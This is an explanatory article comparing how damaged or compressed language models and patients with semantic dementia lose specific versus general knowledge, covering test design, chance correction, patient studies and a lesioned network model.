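# Do language models lose specific knowledge before general knowledge when they are edited or damaged?

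## What counts as specific and general knowledge, and how its loss is measured

The same creature can be called a robin, a bird or an animal. Psychologists call these the subordinate, basic and superordinate levels. People with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, tend to lose the levels in that order. A patient who no longer recognises a robin may still know that it is a bird, and later only that it is an animal. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also hold knowledge at these levels. Researchers and developers sometimes damage it on purpose and sometimes as a side effect of making a model smaller. The question is whether the models also lose narrow distinctions before broad ones.

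The answer depends on what "specific" and "general" mean. It also depends on the test, because broad questions are easier to get right even for a model with very little knowledge left.

### Three contrasts

The category contrast compares a narrow category with a broader one that contains it, such as robin with bird. The property contrast compares a distinctive property with a shared one. In *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015) give the example of a camel, which has a mouth, like most animals, but also a hump, which very few have. Patients with semantic dementia often remember the mouth but forget the hump. Their drawings change in a similar way. One patient in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* at first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but from a year later onward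 drew it with four legs.

The fact-versus-skill contrast is between a single piece of knowledge, such as the capital of France, and an ability used in many tasks, such as reasoning or following instructions.

Writers often don't distinguish knowledge of properties from knowledge of categories. *Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia*, a review of treatments for that condition, also called semantic dementia, puts knowledge of the hummingbird on one scale, from "a small bird that can hover" at the specific end to "an animal" at the general end. That scale mixes a property with a category. The two are related, since people need distinctive properties to tell a hummingbird from a sparrow, but somebody could forget that hummingbirds hover and still pick one out by its size.

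Treating facts as specific knowledge and skills as general knowledge is a more serious mistake, because it can make results appear to point the other way. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of methods for shrinking language models, reports that a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights kept about 84% of its score on knowledge questions after pruning, but only 40% of its score on reasoning. Under that definition, the model would have lost general knowledge first, whereas patients lose specific knowledge first. But reasoning doesn't include facts the way "bird" includes robins, so the result doesn't show whether the pruned model would lose "robin" before "bird".

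### What a language model consists of, and what each intervention changes

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this using its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input. "A robin is a" and "a hammer is a" produce different activations from the same weights.

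Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel. At each token position the channel holds a list of activations, *h*, and a layer updates it in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

new *h* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

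The attention step consists of several parallel attention heads, each of which carries information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), or feed-forward block, works on each position separately, and much of the retrieval of facts seems to happen there. Because every part adds its output to the channel, a researcher can remove one head or a whole layer and the rest of the model will still run, though on altered input.

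Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit in a network often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated, and that a concept such as "robin" may correspond to a pattern spread over many units. Deleting one unit is therefore likely to disturb many pieces of knowledge a little rather than remove one cleanly.

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some weights to zero or removing whole parts, such as layers. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the weights nearest to zero on the assumption that they matter least. Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it, and *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) distinguishes the two methods this way. The rounding can be severe, since 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values but two bits only four. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested models at settings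 from 16 bits per weight down to about 2.6.

In lesioning, a term borrowed from neurology, researchers delete or disturb units, connections or activations to see what breaks. They can choose the place and the severity. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), for example, compares lesions to attention with lesions to feed-forward blocks and finds different patterns of symptoms, so the location of the damage matters as well as the amount. A lesion and a pruning step may change a given weight in the same way, but pruning methods target weights that look expendable and lesion studies don't have to, so the two could easily harm different knowledge.

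Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, for example that a robin is a mammal. The loss of the old answer is intended, so the question is how the edit affects related knowledge, such as whether the model still classifies sparrows as birds.

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Developers divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set. The standard goal, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Many methods attempt less than that. *SoK* (2025), another review, distinguishes methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that suppress it. Suppression can act on the input, the activations or the output scores without changing the weights, so a model that no longer names robins may still hold the knowledge.

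### Why broad questions look robust

Even if a model has no special storage for general knowledge, its answers to broad questions will tend to hold up better under damage than its answers to specific ones. Broad questions have fewer possible answers, so a blind guess is more likely to be right, as with a choice between "bird" and "mammal", where it is right half the time. Broad categories also often have more common names, which appear more often in the training data. And a broad answer stays correct if the mistake is within the category. A model that mistakes a robin for a sparrow is still right that it is a bird.

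Rogers and colleagues base their account of the patients on this last kind of mistake. Telling an item from its close neighbours requires a very precise internal representation, so a slight distortion is enough to make a patient mistake a robin for a sparrow, while mistaking it for a hammer takes a much larger one. This is a real loss of specific before general knowledge, but explaining it doesn't require a separate, protected store of general knowledge. Tests can also show the same pattern when no such loss has occurred, because general answers are easier to guess and use more common words.

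Guessing can produce much higher scores on general knowledge than on specific knowledge. In a hypothetical test with eight species, four birds and four mammals, a model is shown an animal and names its species. The class counts as correct if the named species belongs to the right class. Random guessing scores 12.5% on species and 50% on class. A model that always finds the right class but chooses at random within it scores 25% on species and 100% on class.

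Chance correction rescales the scores so that guessing comes out at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The random guesser now scores 0 on both levels. The model that can identify only the class scores (0.25 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.14 on species and (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 on class.

The correction matters in a case between these two, where damage wipes out the answers to 40% of the questions regardless of category. The model names the right species on the other 60% and guesses among all eight species on the rest. Its species accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/8, or 65%, and its class accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/2, or 80%. Judging by the raw scores, general knowledge seems to have survived better than specific knowledge by 15 percentage points. After correction, both scores are 0.60, the share of questions the model can still answer.

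| How the model answers | Species, raw | Class, raw | Species, corrected | Class, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all eight | 12.5% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Right on 60%, guesses on the rest | 65% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finds the class, guesses within it | 25% | 100% | 0.14 | 1 |

If the damage is unrelated to category, specific and general knowledge get equal scores after correcting for guessing. The scores differ only when the model's wrong answers fall in the correct category more often than random guesses would.

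This kind of rescaling is common in tests of language models. *MuseBench* (2026) applies it to each question separately because its questions offer different numbers of options. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it because raw rates reflect the format of the test as well as the model's behaviour. A negative score means the model did worse than guessing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the random baseline as the lower bound for scores on a public leaderboard.

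The weak point is the value used for chance. Setting it to one divided by the number of options assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge guesses at random, which it may not. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites earlier work in which models generally beat random guessing when they saw only the answer options, and therefore questions whether the random baseline is the right one. Models can also answer open questions correctly without the relevant knowledge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that "Earth" is a correct answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", but anybody could give it without having heard of Fiona Lewis. A better estimate of chance is the model's score on the same test with the key word blanked out.

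### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether specific knowledge is lost before general knowledge needs separate questions at each level of specificity, with word frequency matched across levels, scores corrected for chance, and damage applied at several strengths. Few experiments meet all of these requirements.

Specific and general knowledge need separate questions because, in the eight-species example above, every correct species answer also counts as a correct class answer. Raw class accuracy therefore cannot fall below raw species accuracy, whatever the damage does. If the model has to answer "Is a robin a bird or a mammal?" separately, it can get that question wrong and still pick the robin out from seven other species.

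Some existing measures of category knowledge suit their original purposes but are unsuitable for measuring specific-to-general loss. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) proposes a "conditional accuracy", which counts a question about the broader category only if the model has correctly answered the question about the object itself. This excludes every case in which the model has lost "robin" but kept "bird", which are the cases that would show specific-to-general loss. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) recommends measures that give partial credit for answers on the right branch of the tree. On the path animal, bird, robin, the answer "sparrow" shares two of its three steps with the correct answer and earns two thirds. This score shows how far off an answer is, but an average of many such scores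 doesn't show which level failed.

Models tend to answer in detail even when they have only the coarse fact, so the detail in their free answers is not a reliable measure of how specific their knowledge is. When Yona and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's birth date, it gave three different days, all in 1958, the correct year. A test that records only the first, over-precise answer would miss this general knowledge. Accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average when the researchers reduced a model's sampled answers to what they had in common and accepted correct answers at any level of detail.

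Specific and general words need to be matched for frequency because specific words are usually rarer, though there are exceptions such as "lion", which is more common than the broader term "arthropod". If damage affects rare words most, a model will lose "robin" before "animal" even if specificity makes no difference. There is good evidence that damage can work this way. Singh and colleagues had quantised models define rare and common words, and the definitions of rare words deteriorated more in all eight versions with fewer than two billion weights, significantly so in six.

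Two designs from studies of patients avoid much of this problem. Rogers and colleagues had patients sort largely the same pictures twice, once into animals, plants and manmade objects, and once into finer groups, such as land, water and air creatures for the animals. Both tasks had three options, so the chance of guessing correctly was the same, but patients still did worse on the finer sort. In the other design, patients matched a word such as "cheetah" to one of seven pictures. Depending on the version, the wrong pictures showed other cats, other mammals, other animals, or things that were not animals. Patients did better the less closely related the wrong pictures were to the word. The second design seems stronger because the word stays the same across versions, so its frequency cannot explain the result. It would be easy to adapt for a language model by replacing the pictures with written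 descriptions.

Correcting for chance gives each level the same zero point, but undamaged models can still score higher at one level than another, and the broader level does not always score higher. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models tested in Italian were better at finding the basic-level name for a set of examples ("fir") than the superordinate one ("plant"), perhaps because texts pair the examples with the basic-level name more often. Each level therefore needs its own score from before the damage. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on popular facts and from 10% to 8% on obscure ones, the model still does far better on popular facts, but it has lost 40% of its starting accuracy on them and only 20% on the obscure ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found this pattern in most of their pruned and quantised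 models on one of their two sets of facts. Which kind of knowledge appears more fragile can depend on whether accuracy is compared in percentage points or as a share of the starting score, so a study should report both.

Finally, showing which kind of knowledge is lost first as damage increases requires testing more than one level of damage, because a single level may be too mild for either kind to fail or so severe that both do. When Wu and colleagues removed layers from their models, the gap between the shares of popular and obscure facts retained was widest with 10 to 15% of the model pruned. By 25%, the gap had largely closed in the worst-hit model because it retained almost none of either.

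## How patients with semantic dementia lose concepts

In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients with degenerative brain disease who could no longer identify many words and pictures but could often still say what general kind of thing they stood for. She concluded that knowledge of broad categories outlasts knowledge of detail. She and her colleagues proposed that knowledge of words forms a hierarchy, which people enter at the broadest category. Somebody who hears "robin" would first reach "animal", then "bird", and then "robin". Brain damage that stops this process early would leave only the broad category.

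According to Rogers and colleagues, Warrington's patients probably had semantic dementia, which doctors recognised as a distinct disease only in the late 1980s. The disease shrinks the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. Patients lose knowledge of every kind of thing, whether the test uses words or pictures, but their perception, reasoning, grammar and everyday memory stay close to normal until late in the disease. So when a patient can't name a robin, the cause is unlikely to be poor eyesight or a misunderstood instruction.

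Warrington's patients also showed why her claim is hard to prove. *Naming in semantic dementia* (Lambon Ralph, Graham and colleagues, 1998) points out that these patients understood common words better than rare ones, which could by itself make narrow categories seem to be lost first.

### One patient over two years

Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a man, JL, for two years. At the first assessment, they asked him to list members of various categories. He was just within the normal range for animals and household items, but could name almost no dog breeds or musical instruments. The comparison with healthy people is needed because there are more animals to list than dog breeds. Over later sessions, JL kept naming the most typical animals (cat, dog, horse), but stopped naming others early on.

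JL could also still sort pictures into living things and man-made objects long after he had begun to fail at finer sorting. He did especially badly at sorting animals by size, by ferocity or by whether they were foreign. These are properties rather than narrower categories, so his losses covered both senses of "specific".

The patient JL named a standard set of 260 drawings four times over a year and a half. *The Shadows of Lexical Meaning in Patients with Semantic Impairments* (Hagoort, 1998) reports that he called the elephant "elephant" the first time, "horse" the next two times and "animal" the last time. He therefore used the name of a more familiar animal before he fell back on the broad name. Marking his answers only right or wrong would have recorded a failure at the second session and missed that he still took the elephant for a large animal. At one stage he called every four-legged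 land animal a cat, a dog or a horse. With man-made objects he more often described a broad use, until he could give no defining feature at all.

Even the broadest distinction, between living and man-made things, partly broke down. Hodges and colleagues looked at the errors in which JL gave a name from the wrong category. At the first session, none of these errors involved naming a living thing as a man-made one or the reverse. By the fourth session, almost half did.

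JL's record is detailed, but it can't show why the names for cats, dogs and horses survived, because these animals are typical and people in Britain also see and talk about them all the time.

### Fifteen patients and 57 naming sessions

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, analysed picture naming by 15 patients, most of whom they tested several times over a number of years. Every one of the 57 sessions used the same 48 line drawings, half of them animals and half man-made things such as vehicles and musical instruments. The researchers classified the wrong answers as follows:

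- A superordinate error is a correct name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a dog.
- A semantic error is a wrong name from the same domain, such as "dog" for a pig.
- A cross-domain error is a name from the wrong domain, such as a tool's name for an animal.
- An omission is almost always a failure to give any name.

They then ranked the sessions by naming accuracy and divided them into four groups of 14 or 15. Omissions increased steadily from the best group to the worst. Superordinate errors also increased, but by less. Semantic errors rose and then fell. Cross-domain errors were rare in every group.

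The rise and fall of semantic errors matches the order of JL's answers to the elephant. Patients with moderate damage often settle on the name of something similar, while those with severe damage can't settle on any individual name but can still use a few broad ones. The researchers also found that patients gave more wrong names for animals and more often gave no name for man-made things. They attributed this to animals resembling one another more closely, which makes them easier to confuse.

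Naming errors are weaker evidence that broad knowledge survives than they seem. The most common sign of decline was giving no answer, and a patient who says nothing may or may not know that the picture shows an animal. The researchers also treated sessions with the same patient as independent observations, although one patient took part in ten.

Sorting can test what patients know even when they say nothing, because the tester supplies the category names. Twelve patients sorted the 48 pictures, and eight sorted the printed names on cards. They sorted them first into living and man-made things, then into three finer groups within each. Patients at every level of severity did better at the broad sort than at the finer one. They also did better with pictures than with words, especially in the broad sort.

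Part of that advantage may come from guessing, since the broad sort had two piles and the finer sorts had three. A patient who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 75% on the broad sort and 67% on a finer one. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because patients sorted the same items at both levels. The naming test, however, did not separate specificity from familiarity, which strongly affects these patients' performance.

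### Separating familiarity, typicality and specificity

Lambon Ralph and colleagues measured the size of that influence in a naming study. They had nine patients name 132 pictures and tested which properties of an object predicted success. Familiarity, which healthy people had rated by how often they encountered or thought about the object, correlated with the group's naming success at 0.71. The frequency of the word in speech correlated with it at 0.62. Familiarity and frequency also correlated with each other, at 0.51, but each still predicted naming when the researchers controlled for the other. So did the age at which children learn the word. The same variables mattered in most individual patients, whether they named many pictures or few.

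A horse is a more typical animal than a buffalo and also a more familiar one, so either property could explain why a patient can name horses but not buffaloes.

Rogers and colleagues built their 2015 test battery to separate these influences. Its 86 items form two overlapping sets. One set has 16 groups of three items that are equally familiar but differ in how typical they are of their category. The other has 22 pairs of specific kinds from the same everyday category, one more familiar than the other, such as lion and panther or, for British patients, cheddar and brie. The researchers gave the battery to 15 patients with semantic dementia, 12 healthy people of similar age and education, and ten patients with semantic aphasia, a disorder of comprehension that can follow a stroke in the left side of the brain.

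The stroke patients are a useful comparison because their difficulty seems to have a different cause. The researchers hypothesize that these patients still have the knowledge but have trouble controlling which parts of it come to mind. In earlier studies, they sometimes succeeded with a concept on one test and failed with it on another, and hints helped them considerably. Patients with semantic dementia tended to fail on the same concepts every time, and hints helped them much less.

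#### Naming

Ten of the patients with semantic dementia and seven of the stroke patients did the naming test. The researchers stopped testing the more severely affected dementia patients after one of them could not complete it, so the results don't cover the late stages of the disease. When a patient gave a name that was correct but too broad, such as "bird" for a robin, the tester asked what kind it was, and the answer counted as too broad only if the patient could not improve on it.

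Typicality affected naming even when familiarity was held constant. Patients with semantic dementia named typical items better than atypical ones, healthy people named atypical items better, and stroke patients showed no effect. However, the direct comparison between the two patient groups fell just short of statistical significance. Patients with semantic dementia also more often gave no answer or too broad an answer, while stroke patients more often named something related.

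All the patients were much worse at naming narrow kinds, such as panthers, than they had been at ordinary naming. The researchers call this unsurprising because narrow names are rarer, require the patient to distinguish between more similar things, and are not the names that people produce automatically. The battery matches typical and atypical items for familiarity, but "panther" is still a rarer word than "cat". The naming results therefore can't show that specificity matters in its own right.

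#### Sorting

The sorting test is much better evidence. Fourteen patients with semantic dementia and nine stroke patients sorted pictures into three broad piles and into three finer ones. Neither guessing nor the familiarity of the pictures favoured the broad sort, and the patients did not have to speak. The broad sort came first, so any benefit from practice would have helped the finer one.

Both patient groups still did worse on the finer sort. In the set of familiar and unfamiliar pairs, familiarity made no detectable difference to how well patients sorted the items, although it had made a large difference to how well they named them. Losing only the knowledge of unfamiliar things would not produce this pattern. According to the researchers, a patient whose idea of a panther has blurred may mistake a panther for a lion but will still put it with the land animals.

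Typicality mattered mostly in the finer sort. A few atypical animals, such as penguins and frogs, could reasonably go in more than one pile, so the researchers repeated the analysis without six items on which healthy people had disagreed. The patients with semantic dementia then sorted 91% of the typical and moderately typical items correctly, but only 64% of the atypical ones, compared with 98% for healthy people. Much of the patients' drop in accuracy on the finer sort therefore came from unusual members of a category, and they placed ordinary members nearly as well as in the coarser sort.

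The finer piles for animals (land, water and air creatures) are based on habitat, so failing to sort them doesn't show that someone can't tell a mammal from a bird. The finer piles for manmade objects (vehicles, clothing and tools) are closer to ordinary subcategories.

#### Matching words to pictures, and listing category members

The same patients took the word–picture matching test and were more accurate when the wrong pictures were less closely related to the word. This relatedness had a smaller effect on the patients with semantic dementia than on the stroke patients, while familiarity had a larger one. Healthy people took only the hardest version, so the results don't show how much easier the other versions are for people without brain damage.

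In the last test, participants had a minute to list members of a category. Healthy people averaged 15.4 words for broad categories such as vehicles and 13.6 for narrower ones such as boats, so the researchers scored each patient relative to healthy people at the same level. Patients with semantic dementia scored worse on narrow categories than on broad ones. The stroke patients were equally poor at both, and over a third of their answers were repetitions or did not belong to the category, compared with 5% among the patients with dementia. One stroke patient, asked for birds, began with "parrot" and went on to "monkey, koala, cat, dog".

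| Test | Finer distinctions harder: semantic dementia | Finer distinctions harder: stroke | Unfamiliar items harder: semantic dementia | Unfamiliar items harder: stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Word–picture matching | Yes | Yes, more strongly | Yes, more strongly | Yes |
| Listing category members | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |

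In three of the four tests, the stroke patients also had more trouble with finer distinctions, although they probably still had the underlying knowledge. Rogers and colleagues expected this because noisy retrieval can blur a concept just as damage to stored knowledge can. A patient who fails on "robin" and succeeds on "animal" may therefore still have their knowledge of robins. To establish that knowledge is lost, a researcher also needs to check whether the patient fails consistently and whether hints help.

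### When "animal" becomes easier than "bird"

Healthy people recognise a picture as a bird faster and more accurately than as an animal, an effect that psychologists call the basic-level advantage. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, reported the reverse in patients with semantic dementia. The results from healthy people count against another objection, that broad questions might be easier for everyone and brain damage makes the difference more visible.

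A conference poster on the same topic by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, gives the details of one experiment. Nine patients saw a word such as "kingfisher", "bird" or "animal", followed by a picture, and judged whether the two matched. The researchers measured performance as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of matching pairs that a patient accepts, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matching pairs that he or she wrongly accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A patient who accepts everything has equal rates and scores zero, so a habit of saying yes earns nothing.

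The two patients with the mildest dementia still showed the normal advantage for "bird" over "animal", but the six with the most severe dementia did reliably better with "animal". Across the group, performance was worse for more specific names, and the researchers found no impairment at the broadest level. Word difficulty can't explain why "animal" outlasts "bird", because healthy people find "bird" easier.

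Only one patient fell between the mild and severe groups, so the experiment does not show when the order changes. Non-matching pairs can also be easier to reject at the broad level, because a picture that doesn't match "animal" has to show something other than an animal, while a picture that doesn't match "bird" can show another animal, such as a fish.

The researchers also produced the reversal in healthy people by hurrying them. Participants heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to answer exactly on the last one. When the deadline gave them the time they usually needed for basic-level names, they did best with "bird". As the researchers shortened the deadline, first by 250 and then by 400 milliseconds, this advantage disappeared and participants became more accurate with "animal" than with "bird".

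Rogers, Watling and colleagues explain both results by the range of ideas each name covers. "Animal" applies to very different creatures, so a rough impression of the picture is enough to bring the name to mind. "Bird" needs a more precise impression, but once a person has one, the name comes quickly because birds are so alike. Hurried people and people with damaged knowledge both must rely on a rough impression. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, prefer an explanation based on the simplicity of the categories, but they call the results for both groups impressive.

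### Does the mind go from general to specific?

There is good evidence that patients with semantic dementia lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, but it does not establish Warrington's explanation. The psychologists Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza tested her account in 1989. If a patient who hears "robin" gets only as far as "animal", he should be able to tell a robin from a hammer but have great trouble telling it from another animal. They studied a man who fitted Warrington's description in that he could classify words he couldn't identify. He did not have the extra difficulty telling apart items from the same category that her account predicts.

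Rapp and Caramazza concluded that success with broad categories need not mean that people reach the broad category first. A patient might instead have kept incomplete information about each word. Someone who remembers only that a robin has wings, or only that it lays eggs, can work out that it is an animal, but identifying it as a robin takes particular details, such as the red breast. Broad questions would then survive because more of the remaining information helps to answer them. This explanation does not fit the patient perfectly either, since "has wings" can't separate a robin from a sparrow, and one would still expect some extra confusion between similar things.

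Later researchers found this confusion in patients with semantic dementia. In a 2004 study, Rogers and colleagues gave two severely impaired patients 80 words, each with a choice of two pictures. For "duck", the wrong picture was a penguin, a frog, a goat or a trumpet on different occasions. Both patients did worst when the wrong picture was closely related and best when it was unrelated. An earlier patient, EP, and the 14 patients who took the larger matching test in 2015 showed a similar pattern. Rapp and Caramazza's result therefore doesn't seem to hold for semantic dementia in general.

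These findings remove an objection to Warrington's account without confirming it, because blurred knowledge would also lead patients to confuse similar things. The two explanations lead to different predictions about fruit. In a strict hierarchy, anyone who identifies something as a fruit must already have identified it as a living thing. But fruits look somewhat like small manmade objects, and people handle them in similar ways, so someone whose knowledge has blurred might mistake an apple for something manmade. A network model that Rogers and colleagues had trained to link the names, descriptions and appearances of objects predicted this mistake, and they tested the prediction by having patients sort pictures that included fruit and vegetables.

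The most severely impaired patients scored at or below chance when deciding whether fruits were living or man-made, but made almost no mistakes when choosing between land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. For animals and man-made objects, the usual order held. The broad question may have been harder for fruits because "living" is an odd description of a picked apple, although "man-made" fits it even less well. A bigger limitation is that the pattern was much less clear with written words, which were the subject of Warrington's account, and for which there were only five observations from the more impaired half of the group.

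Even so, the picture results are hard to reconcile with a fixed order from general to specific. They suggest that patients keep a broad distinction when the members of each category resemble one another, but can lose it before a narrower one when the members differ.

Damage to comprehension does not always spare the broader name. Forde and Humphreys, in *Naming a giraffe but not an animal*, described a patient with impaired semantic knowledge who could produce names like "giraffe" but not superordinate names like "animal". Crutch and Warrington (2008), in *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names*, asked patients to find a picture given either its own name, such as "goose", or its category, such as "bird". Three patients with semantic dementia did better with the category. Four stroke patients did worse with the category in every version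 of the task, and in a second experiment they also understood "dog" less well than "Dalmatian".

Crutch and Warrington found no existing theory that could easily explain the stroke patients' results. One possibility draws on Rogers and colleagues' explanation of why common words give such patients little advantage in naming. Common words tend to have more meanings ("bird" is also British slang for a woman), so a person who has trouble controlling what comes to mind may struggle to pick the right one. Category names are often common words, so their frequency could help patients with semantic dementia but hinder patients with stroke.

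## A network model of semantic dementia with its connections cut

The network that predicted the patients' mistakes with fruit may also explain why patients lose specific knowledge first. After training it, Rogers and colleagues cut some of its connections at random and gave it versions of the patients' tests. As the damage increased, its errors changed much as the patients' did. But when Guest and Cooper rebuilt the network in *Semantic Cognition* (2012), their version worked normally until they damaged it, and then made mistakes that patients hardly ever make.

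### How the network works

The network has three layers of units. Each visual unit stands for a visible feature, such as having limbs or being round. Each verbal unit stands for something people say about an object, such as its name ("goose"), a property ("can fly") or a fact ("lives in Africa"). The third layer, which the researchers call semantic, is a hidden layer between the other two, and its units have no assigned meaning. Semantic units connect in both directions to the visual and verbal units, and also to one another. The visual and verbal layers have no direct connection, so information must pass through the semantic layer to get from a picture to a name. Guest and Cooper count 64 visual units, 151 verbal units (40 of them for names) and 64 semantic units.

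Every unit has an activation between 0 and 1. To update unit *j*, the network multiplies the activation of each unit connected to it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, subtracts 2, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

new *a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ))

Positive weights raise a unit's activation and negative weights lower it. Because of the subtraction, a unit stays mostly off unless other units turn it on.

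To show the network a picture, the researchers fix the visual units at the object's pattern and let activation spread for three time steps. Then they release the visual units, and the whole network keeps updating until the activations stop changing. This stable state is an attractor, which means the network also reaches it from similar starting points. In the trained network, the attractor for a picture of a swan includes the swan's visual features, its verbal properties and its name.

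### How training sets the weights

The researchers made up 48 objects, eight in each of six categories: birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. They based the objects' properties on healthy people's lists of properties for 62 real objects and drawings of 64. In both, animals shared many properties and man-made objects shared few.

The researchers wrote a template for each category, in which a typical property had an 80% chance of appearing in any one member and an idiosyncratic property had a 20% chance. A bird therefore had most of the properties typical of animals, most of those typical of birds, and a few others at random.

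Each object had one name, at the level people would normally use for it. Five of the birds had their own names (chicken, raven, swan, ostrich and penguin), while the other three were all called "bird". Five mammals also had their own names, and three were called "animal".

On each training trial, the network received an object's picture, description or name and produced visual and verbal activations. Backpropagation then changed all the weights slightly to reduce the difference between these activations and the correct ones. After 400 passes through the training items, every visual and verbal unit came within 0.05 of its correct value.

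The network learned its own patterns for the semantic layer during training. Objects that look alike and have similar descriptions push the weights in similar directions, so they end up with similar semantic patterns. The patterns for birds were close to one another, further from those for mammals, and very different from those for man-made objects. The pattern for the word "bird" resembled those for individual birds because the researchers paired the word with a randomly chosen bird each time, and the network learned to respond with the properties that most birds share.

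### Cutting the connections

The researchers imitated the disease by setting a random share of all the weights to zero. They repeated this 100 times at each of five severities and averaged the results, so that losing a few important connections by chance would not decide the outcome. The network had no further training after the cuts, whereas patients go on seeing and naming things as their disease progresses.

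In the naming test, the network's answer was the name unit with the highest activation, if that activation exceeded 0.5. If no name unit exceeded 0.5, the researchers recorded an omission. They tested the 28 objects that had names of their own, leaving out fruit because the patients' naming test did not include any.

The network's naming accuracy came closest to that of the four groups of patient sessions with 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of its connections removed. The researchers chose these levels to match overall accuracy, so the test was whether the network's mix of errors also matched the patients'.

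The network's errors matched the patients', at least in outline. With more damage, omissions increased, and superordinate errors increased by less. Wrong names from the same domain rose and then fell, and names from the wrong domain were rare throughout. Like the patients, the network also gave more wrong names for animals and omitted more names for man-made objects.

A simulated drawing test gave a similar result for properties. The researchers gave the damaged network a name, or showed it a picture and then took the picture away, and counted every visual unit that settled above 0.5 as part of the drawing. The network left out distinctive properties far more often than properties common to most animals or most man-made objects, which it almost never left out. Three patients, one each at an early, middle and late stage of the disease, showed the same pattern when they drew 56 animals and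 man-made objects. The patients and the network also added shared properties where they didn't belong, such as four legs on a swan.

### Why distinctive properties fail first

Rogers and colleagues explain these results with the example of a zebra and a horse, although neither is among the network's named animals. The activations of the 64 semantic units give each object a position in a 64-dimensional space, where similar objects lie close together. The network has to turn on "has stripes" at the zebra's position but not at the nearby positions of horses and other animals without stripes. It can turn on "has eyes" anywhere in the large region that animals occupy.

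Damage moves an object away from its proper position. Suppose, for simplicity, that the space has one dimension, with the zebra at 0, the horse at 1 and the hammer at 10. "Has stripes" comes on only within 0.4 of the zebra's proper position, and "has eyes" comes on anywhere below 5. If damage moves the zebra to 0.6, the network loses the stripes but keeps the eyes. The zebra would have to move more than eight times as far for the network to lose the eyes too.

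Feedback between the layers then makes the mistake worse. In the undamaged network, the units for stripes help keep the semantic layer at the zebra's position. Without them, the remaining visual and verbal pattern matches a horse's and pushes the semantic layer the rest of the way to the horse's position, so the network gives the name "horse". If the semantic layer instead settles at a position that doesn't match any name, no name unit passes 0.5 and the network gives no answer.

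With severe damage, the attractors for different animals merge into one, which has only the properties that most animals share. That state doesn't correspond to any individual animal's name, so the network produces fewer wrong names from the same domain. But it still sometimes produces the name "animal", because the merged state resembles the one that word produces in an undamaged network.

Feedback is needed here only to explain why the damaged network turns a zebra into a complete horse instead of just leaving off the stripes. The difference between small and large regions should matter in any network that gives similar things similar internal patterns. That could include a transformer, even though it doesn't keep updating until it reaches a stable state.

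The explanation also implies that a broad property is robust only if the things that share it lie close together in the network's representation. Fruits and animals are both living, but the network placed fruits nearer to man-made objects. At every level of damage, it sorted fruits into their own category better than it sorted them as living or man-made. The researchers had made the fruits resemble man-made objects because they did so in drawings by healthy people. The prediction about patients was still a real test, since the network's design didn't guarantee that patients would make the same mistake.

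### How much depends on the researchers' choices

The order in which the network lost knowledge depended on the structure of its training items, which the researchers had designed by hand. The network therefore shows what can happen when damage affects knowledge of a world in which animals resemble one another and differ sharply from tools. The design seems not to have been quite right, because in the drawing test the damaged network, unlike the patients, left out a larger share of the properties of man-made objects than of animals. Rogers and colleagues suggest that they may have given the man-made objects too many distinctive visual properties.

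The choice of names is a bigger problem for the naming results. In each pass through the training items, three birds had the name "bird", but only one had the name "swan". The network therefore had three times as much practice producing the broad name, which could have made that name more robust regardless of how broad it was. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary frequency and that networks of this kind are sensitive to it.

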